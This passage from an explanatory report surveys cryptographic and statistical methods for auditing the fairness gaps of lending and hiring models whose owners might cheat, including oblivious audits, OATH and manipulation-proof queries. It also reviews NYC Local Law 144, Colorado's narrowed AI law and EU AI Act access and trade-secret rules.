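Segal and colleagues earlier proposed altering public records at random, which is a weaker answer to the same problem. The owner can't predict the alterations when it commits to its model, so the statistical argument works for the population of altered records. But they also assume that unfair models are unfair on altered records. This has to hold for every model an owner might submit, and nobody has proved that it does.

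Making ten versions each of 1,000 public records also doesn't add people, so the auditor can't count them as 10,000 in the sample-size formula. Luck and colleagues think secure audits on known public data are unlikely, so fresh records are a much better choice whenever the auditor can get them.

### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

A zero-knowledge proof for every customer's decision would show that the tested model is the one in use, but this takes too much computation for large models. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose a safeguard that needs less computation, for an owner that runs its model without proofs.

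An ordinary audit can depend on very few answers. With 200 people in each group, two decisions are enough to move the gap by 0.01. An oblivious audit prevents the owner from knowing which answers will count:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of people.
2. The owner runs its model on all of them, stores the decisions and sends the auditor a short digest that fixes them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random part of the candidate set and reads only those decisions.
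4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks some of the decisions against answers it already knows.

Step 3 uses private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry of a database without revealing which one. The auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The owner multiplies each stored decision by the encrypted number at its position and adds up the results without decrypting anything. The other decisions contribute zero, so the total is an encryption of the decision the auditor wants.

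The retrieval is fast. In a database of 128 KiB, which can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, one lookup takes 1.1 milliseconds and transfers 8 KiB of data. After some preparation, 7,000 lookups would take about 8 seconds and transfer less than 60 MB. The owner also has to run its model on the whole candidate set, but can do so without encryption.

Godinot and colleagues state that the auditor learns nothing beyond the decisions it selects. This seems too optimistic, because private information retrieval hides the auditor's choice from the owner but doesn't by itself hide the rest of the database from the auditor. In the scheme they use, each reply covers a whole column of the owner's table of decisions, so the auditor could decrypt more than it asked for. An owner worried about model extraction should insist on a version that reveals only the chosen entry, as oblivious transfer does.

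The known answers in step 4 link the test to the model in use. The auditor can get them by using the lender's service as an ordinary customer. A broker that works with the lender already has some from past applications, provided the model hasn't changed since. If any of these decisions comes out differently in the test, the auditor knows something is wrong.

The next table shows the calculated chance of detecting changed answers with 50 known-answer checks. Godinot and colleagues set the tolerance at half each model's gap, made the candidate set twice as large as the audit set, and assumed that the owner fails to recognize a check 80% of the time. HateDay is a collection of Twitter posts from one day.

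| Dataset and attribute | Smallest group | True gap | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.164 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 0.148 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 40% | 0.028 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit card clients, education | 18% | 0.044 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 0.008 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but this gain depends on how the owner behaves. The calculation assumes that the owner changes just enough answers to hide half its gap in an ordinary audit, but hides the entire gap in an oblivious audit because it can't predict how the random sample will turn out. Hiding the entire gap takes about twice the share of changed answers, which explains the doubling. The chance of detection would be lower for an owner willing to risk failing. The more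 dependable benefit is that a dishonest owner can no longer be certain of passing.

The result for HateDay is weak because the gap was tiny and the smallest group made up only 8% of the data. A few changed answers in a small group can shift its rate, and checks spread over the whole candidate set rarely include those answers. Detecting them with 95% probability would take about 5,200 checks by the same formula.

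Godinot and colleagues recommend balanced sampling of the groups, and the checks should be balanced too. If the auditor takes 25 of its 50 checks from each group, the chance of detection for HateDay rises from 2.8% to about 16%. This chance depends little on which group contains the changed answers, because shifting the larger group's rate by the same amount takes many more changed answers.

The candidate set must also resemble the lender's real applicants. Secure computation with private test records, as in VerifyML, needs no shared candidate set but is far slower.

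### Queries that fix the gap

Yan and Zhang (2022) take another approach, which they call manipulation-proofness. The auditor chooses its queries so that all models of the known type that give the same answers also have nearly the same gap. The audit result then still holds if the owner switches to another model of that type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to those queries.

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a certain income and refuses everyone below it. The lender refuses an applicant with $40,000 and approves one with $41,000, so its threshold lies between these amounts. If 2% of older applicants and 1% of young ones have incomes in that range, moving the threshold within it can change the gap by at most 0.02. The auditor can narrow a range of $0 to $128,000 to one $1,000 wide with seven queries, halving it each time.

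This works poorly for flexible models, because two of them can make the same predictions for everyone the auditor queries and different predictions for everyone else. If the model can treat each possible applicant independently, the auditor has to query 95% of each group to determine the gap to within 0.05. The auditor also has to know what type of model the owner uses, which a lender may not want to reveal.

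Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that the number of manipulation-proof queries grows with the number needed to reconstruct the model. Answering that many queries exposes the model to copying. It also means that an owner bound by the answers can hardly change the model, even to improve it. Manipulation-proof queries are therefore most useful for simple models that the owner doesn't expect to update much.

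### Certifying the decisions that customers get

The auditor can avoid the question of whether the test matches real use by testing the decisions that customers actually receive. The system that Franzese and colleagues published in 2025, called OATH, does this with zero-knowledge proofs. In *OATH*, an earlier version of the paper, Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) divide the process into three phases:

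1. The owner commits to a model and proves that its gap on a calibration dataset is below the tolerance.
2. Each customer sends the owner a signed application and receives a signed decision. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of both, which doesn't reveal them.
3. After a while, the owner proves to the auditor that the gap among all these decisions is below the tolerance. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the decision came from the committed model and that the record matches the customer's hash.

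If a record doesn't match, the signatures show whether the customer or the owner is at fault. Customers take no part in the audit itself.

The owner doesn't have to prove every decision because a false gap requires many false records. If the reported gap is off by e, the approval rate of at least one group must be off by e/2 or more, so at least that share of the group's records must be wrong. With v checks per group, the chance of missing all of them is at most

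(1 − e/2)^v

Franzese and colleagues recommend 7,600 checks in total, or 3,800 per group. With that many, the probability of missing an error of 0.01 in the gap is about five in a billion. One passage in their paper gives this probability for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7%. About 600 checks per group are enough for a 95% chance of detecting such an error. The required number doesn't grow with the number of customers.

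On a laptop, the first phase took between 10 and 157 seconds, depending on the dataset. Each customer's query took about a quarter of a second. The final audit of a logistic regression, with 7,600 checks, took about 83 minutes.

The checks don't delay customers, but they still take a long time for large models. The paper cites a proof system that takes about nine minutes for one prediction by ResNet-101, a large image network. At that speed, 7,600 checks would take 47 days on one machine, and 1,200 checks would take about a week.

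In the 2024 version, the owner can meet the tolerance by giving each group its own score threshold. A US lender could not do this for race or gender, because fair lending law forbids using them in the decision. It would need a model that meets the tolerance with a single threshold.

The audit also relies on customers to send their hashes. If many don't, the result covers only those who did. A broker could solve this by sending the hash for every application it passes on, with a third party as the auditor. The security proof assumes that customers give true information, that no two parties collude, and that neither the owner nor the auditor can invent customers.

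The choice of fairness measure affects how soon the auditor gets a result, because the auditor can measure approval rates at once but must wait until the loans have run to measure error rates. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, a student project by Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), extends OATH to individual fairness by comparing the decisions for every pair of similar customers. For 10,000 customers, that means checking about 50 million pairs.

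Even when the audit succeeds, it detects unfairness only after people have received the decisions. *AudiFair* can stop an unfair model before then but can't show what happens afterward, so a cautious regulator would want both kinds of test.

### When the population changes

OATH's result has no sampling error for the customers it covers, but it may not hold for later customers. The same model can meet a tolerance in one population and miss it in another, as in the example of the bank's second model. A gradual fall in young workers' repayment rate would have the same effect.

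If new kinds of people replace at most a share τ of each group's applicants, each group's approval rate changes by at most τ, so the gap between the rates changes by at most 2τ. A client that has certified a gap of at most 0.03 and tolerates 0.05 can be sure the gap is still within its tolerance only if τ is at most 0.01. Real changes in the population usually change the gap by less than 2τ, but the client can't count on that.

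In *Algorithmic fairness*, Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) treat fairness as a property to monitor while a system is running. They model its decisions as a series of coin tosses whose odds may change over time, so the auditor has to decide how far back to look.

Suppose a lender decides on 2,000 applicants from each group every month and approves about 30% of them. At δ = 0.05, the normal approximation adds 0.024 to the empirical gap with one month of data and 0.007 with a year of data. But if the gap was zero in the first month and has grown by 0.01 each month since, it is 0.11 in the twelfth month, while the yearly average is 0.055. A longer period gives a more precise estimate, but the population it describes may have changed. The auditor should report recent months separately, even if many of those results are undecided.

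### Which updates preserve the result

Any update to the model requires a new commitment. Repeating the whole test every time takes a lot of resources, and many updates change individual decisions without affecting the gap. For example, if a lender refuses 50 young applicants it used to approve and approves 50 other young applicants it used to refuse, the approval rate for young applicants stays the same.

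Ajarra and Basu study which updates preserve an audited property in this way. The owner tells the auditor which class of models it may move to. The auditor estimates the gap from a random sample labeled by the current model, then looks for models in the class that have the same gap. It has to find one such model in "weak" auditing and all of them in "strong" auditing. From a strong audit, the owner learns exactly which updates are allowed.

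They prove that both are possible for any finite class, but not for every infinite one. For weak auditing of infinite classes, the sample size needed depends on the SP dimension, a new complexity measure named after statistical parity (another name for demographic parity). It reflects how hard it is to audit the gap, so an auditor may not have to learn the model.

The reasoning behind Claim 1 can be used to estimate how many people are needed to test a finite list of models. With ε = δ = 0.05 and an empirical gap of zero, testing one model takes 3,506 people per group. Testing 1,000 candidate updates on the same people takes 9,032 per group, only 2.6 times as many, because the required sample grows logarithmically with the number of models.

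Ajarra and Basu assume that the auditor knows the class of possible updates, which conflicts with keeping the model secret. If there are only a few possible updates, the owner could instead commit to all of them before the auditor draws the sample, then prove each one's gap. But a model trained on next year's repayments can't be included in this year's commitments, so it needs a new commitment and fresh test records.

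After a small update, the owner can commit to the new model and prove that its decisions match the old model's on a fresh random sample of 150 people from each group. An update can move the gap by 0.02 only if the shares of the two groups whose decisions change add up to at least 2%. In that case, the chance that all 300 people keep their old decisions is less than 5%. An update that changes more decisions may also leave the gap unchanged, but the client needs a larger test to find out.

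## What laws require of audits and how they protect trade secrets

A client can ask a model's owner for a statistical certificate, but few laws require the owner to provide one. New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law requiring bias audits, requires much weaker evidence. The EU's AI Act provides deeper access to the model, but only to authorities, not to clients.

### New York City's bias audits

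Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies in New York City may not use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the software moves forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. The result is the group's impact ratio. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

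The auditor must not work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the software. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the vendor can hire one itself. The employer must publish the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios on its website. These figures reveal very little about the model. In the rule's invented example, which has 14 combined groups, the 14 selection counts carry at most about 100 bits.

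The law sets no equivalent of ε. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, although general discrimination law still applies. The law sets no δ or minimum sample either. An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has not defined that phrase. The auditor may also leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers may not infer people's race or sex for the audit, unlike the lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited.

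For software that gives scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

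### When a ratio and a difference disagree

People usually judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination, and one of those agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended disparities of this kind, but workers can still sue over them.

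A model can pass the four-fifths rule and fail a test with ε = 0.05, or the other way round:

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 7% | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 80% and 70% | 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.67 |

The four-fifths rule allows a difference of up to a fifth of the higher rate, so the two standards agree only when the higher rate is 25%. The ratio is stricter when the higher rate is below 25%, and the difference is stricter when it is above. Counting refusals instead of approvals also changes the ratio but not the size of the difference. A client that has to satisfy both standards should test for both.

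The methods described earlier also work for ratios. The client multiplies the higher rate by 0.8 and tests whether the lower rate exceeds the result. Suppose both groups have the same true rate and the client wants a 90% chance of certifying the model at δ = 0.05. Under the normal approximation, the test requires about 440 people per group if the rate is 50%, 1,000 if it is 30% and 4,000 if it is 10%.

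The groups in the city's example are too small for this. At selection rates of around 48%, it would take about 480 people per group, but the largest of the 14 combined groups has only 412. The software selected 7 of the 17 Native American women in the smallest group. The group's impact ratio is 0.79, and selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The rule's second example has a group of four women, two of whom scored above the median. That group's ratio is 0.67, and it would be 1.00 if one more woman had scored above the median.

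Because the groups are so small, at least one of the 14 ratios would fall below 0.8 more than nine times in ten even if the software selected every applicant with the same probability of 48%. Leaving out the three groups that make up less than 2% of the applicants lowers that chance, but it stays above 50%.

### What reviews of the audits found

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116 in reports posted by 31 organisations up to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The low number doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers only software whose output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this definition.

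Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Fair software would often produce such a ratio in small groups, so this figure is a poor measure of how much of the software is biased.

Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the calculations leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far each ratio could move if all the omitted applicants belonged to a single group. The city's example has 250 such applicants, so by this method the ratio for Native American women could be anything from 0.05 to 1.84. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The share is still 28% if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones.

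Some audits hardly tested the software. About 16% of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor made up the scores with a random number generator. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies, even if little or none of it comes from that employer. Employers set different cutoff scores, so the same software can have different effects at different companies.

New York City checked companies' AI hiring audits poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller that covers July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line, and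 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and seeing demonstrations of their software.

When Gerchick and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no enforcement action under the law, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The department has since become more aggressive. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. Better enforcement would catch missing or incomplete audits, but it wouldn't increase the statistical power of an audit of 17 people.

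### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their high-risk systems every year, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It removes what DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) calls the "affirmative duty" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that it also removes the annual assessments.

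Colorado's AI law now requires only that consumers be informed and records kept when software materially influences an important decision about someone. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

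The records may help an investigator later, but a client who wants to know a model's fairness gap gains little from the new law.

### What European authorities may see

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. Their developers must check the training data for bias and document how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. But the Act sets no tolerance, error probability or sample size, and developers usually assess whether their own systems comply.

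The Act gives public authorities access in stages. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises a high-risk system gets full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. For a bank's lending model, this is normally the financial supervisor. To see the source code, the authority must give reasons and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
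- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can make with the data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, they can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test. A black-box fairness test would suit this purpose well, since the authority can require the owner to cooperate and the test doesn't need the code.

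Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A broker therefore can't get a copy of the lender's file from the supervisor. A company that buys a high-risk system for its own use gets more information, because the instructions must describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups.

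The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### When an explanation would reveal a trade secret

EU data protection law gives people a separate right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

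In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable them to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

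A company may object that even this would reveal a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, according to an account of the ruling on the legal news site Mondaq. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. Under the ruling, a country can't decide the matter in advance for all cases, as Austria had done with a rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

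The explanation that the court suggested resembles the counterfactuals that Yadav and colleagues studied. A single counterfactual can reveal a simple linear model's whole decision rule, so the owner of such a model has a serious objection to giving this kind of explanation. One explanation reveals much less about a large neural network, so its owner's objection is weaker.

The ruling is of little help to a client who wants to measure a fairness gap. The right belongs to the person the decision is about, and an explanation of one refusal doesn't reveal approval rates. A broker could collect explanations from many of its customers with their consent, but to test demographic parity it would need only the decisions, which it already has.

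### How much access auditors should have

An audit under Local Law 144 needs only a model's outputs, while the AI Act allows a supervisor to look inside the model. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) want auditors to have the weights and information about how the owner built and uses the system. They argue that nobody can try every input, so an auditor who sees only outputs will miss rare failures. Such an auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks some answers. And a model may pass simple statistical tests of discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, especially if the owner knows the tests and adjusts the model's answers to pass them.

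These arguments are strong for audits that search for dangerous or unusual behaviour, but weaker for a test of approval rates, which an auditor can measure from outputs alone if the answers come from the real model. To judge whether a disparity in those rates is unlawful, though, a court may also need to know why the lender uses a criterion and whether a less harmful one would work as well. The lender's documents and training data can help to answer those questions.

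*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which appeared later in 2024, takes black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. Cen and Alur argue that test results clearly reflect the system itself, while evidence from its code or training is less conclusive. They add that the same test still works after the owner changes the type of model, and that an auditor can run it before anyone uses the system. They accept that outputs can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, and would base further access on the evidence that the particular claim requires. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support giving an auditor more than outputs when the question requires it.

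Model owners have three main objections to fuller access. Anyone with the weights can immediately copy the model, leaked code or weights can help attackers find inputs that trick the system, and the training data may contain confidential customer records. Legislators have taken such concerns seriously. California's privacy law, for example, requires some companies to submit risk assessments but lets them leave out trade secrets.

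In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and named input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The final Act nevertheless allows access to source code only as a last resort.

Casper and colleagues propose a compromise called "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model through a special interface, but can't copy the weights. The owner can add protections such as a secure room and a confidentiality agreement. This answers most of the objection about copying, though the owner still has to trust the auditor not to reconstruct the model from the results. The auditor also has to trust the owner to load the same model that customers get.

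The table compares these arrangements with the others from the client's point of view.

| Arrangement | Whom the client must trust | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published audit, as in New York | the auditor, and whoever supplied the data | rates and ratios for each group |
| Client queries the model itself | the owner, to answer with the model in use | every decision it asks for |
| Auditor examines the model in a secure environment | the auditor, and the owner to load the right model | what the auditor's report contains |
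| Access for a regulator only | the regulator's skill and independence | a verdict at most, and often nothing |
| Cryptographic proof | the software and the source of the test records, plus a link to the model in use | a verdict, or the rates in each group |

Giving a regulator access to the model protects the owner's trade secrets well, but New York's experience shows how much then depends on the regulator. A client can't tell whether the inspection a model passed was careful or careless. A cryptographic proof lets the client check that the calculation was done correctly, but somebody still has to choose the fairness measure, the tolerance and the people in the test.

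There is no well-known case of a regulator accepting a cryptographic fairness proof as evidence of legal compliance. The systems described earlier are mostly research prototypes, and neither Local Law 144 nor the AI Act mentions zero-knowledge proofs. A New York employer could publish a proof alongside its audit but not instead of it, because the law requires an independent auditor and public figures. The city's audits normally use past decisions about real applicants, which is the kind of data that OATH checks. A proof could show that the published counts came from those decisions and that one committed model made the decisions. Readers can't verify either of these from a table on a website.

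Under the AI Act, a model's owner could include a proof in its technical documentation. The supervisor could still demand the underlying data, so the proof would be more useful to clients, who cannot demand the data.
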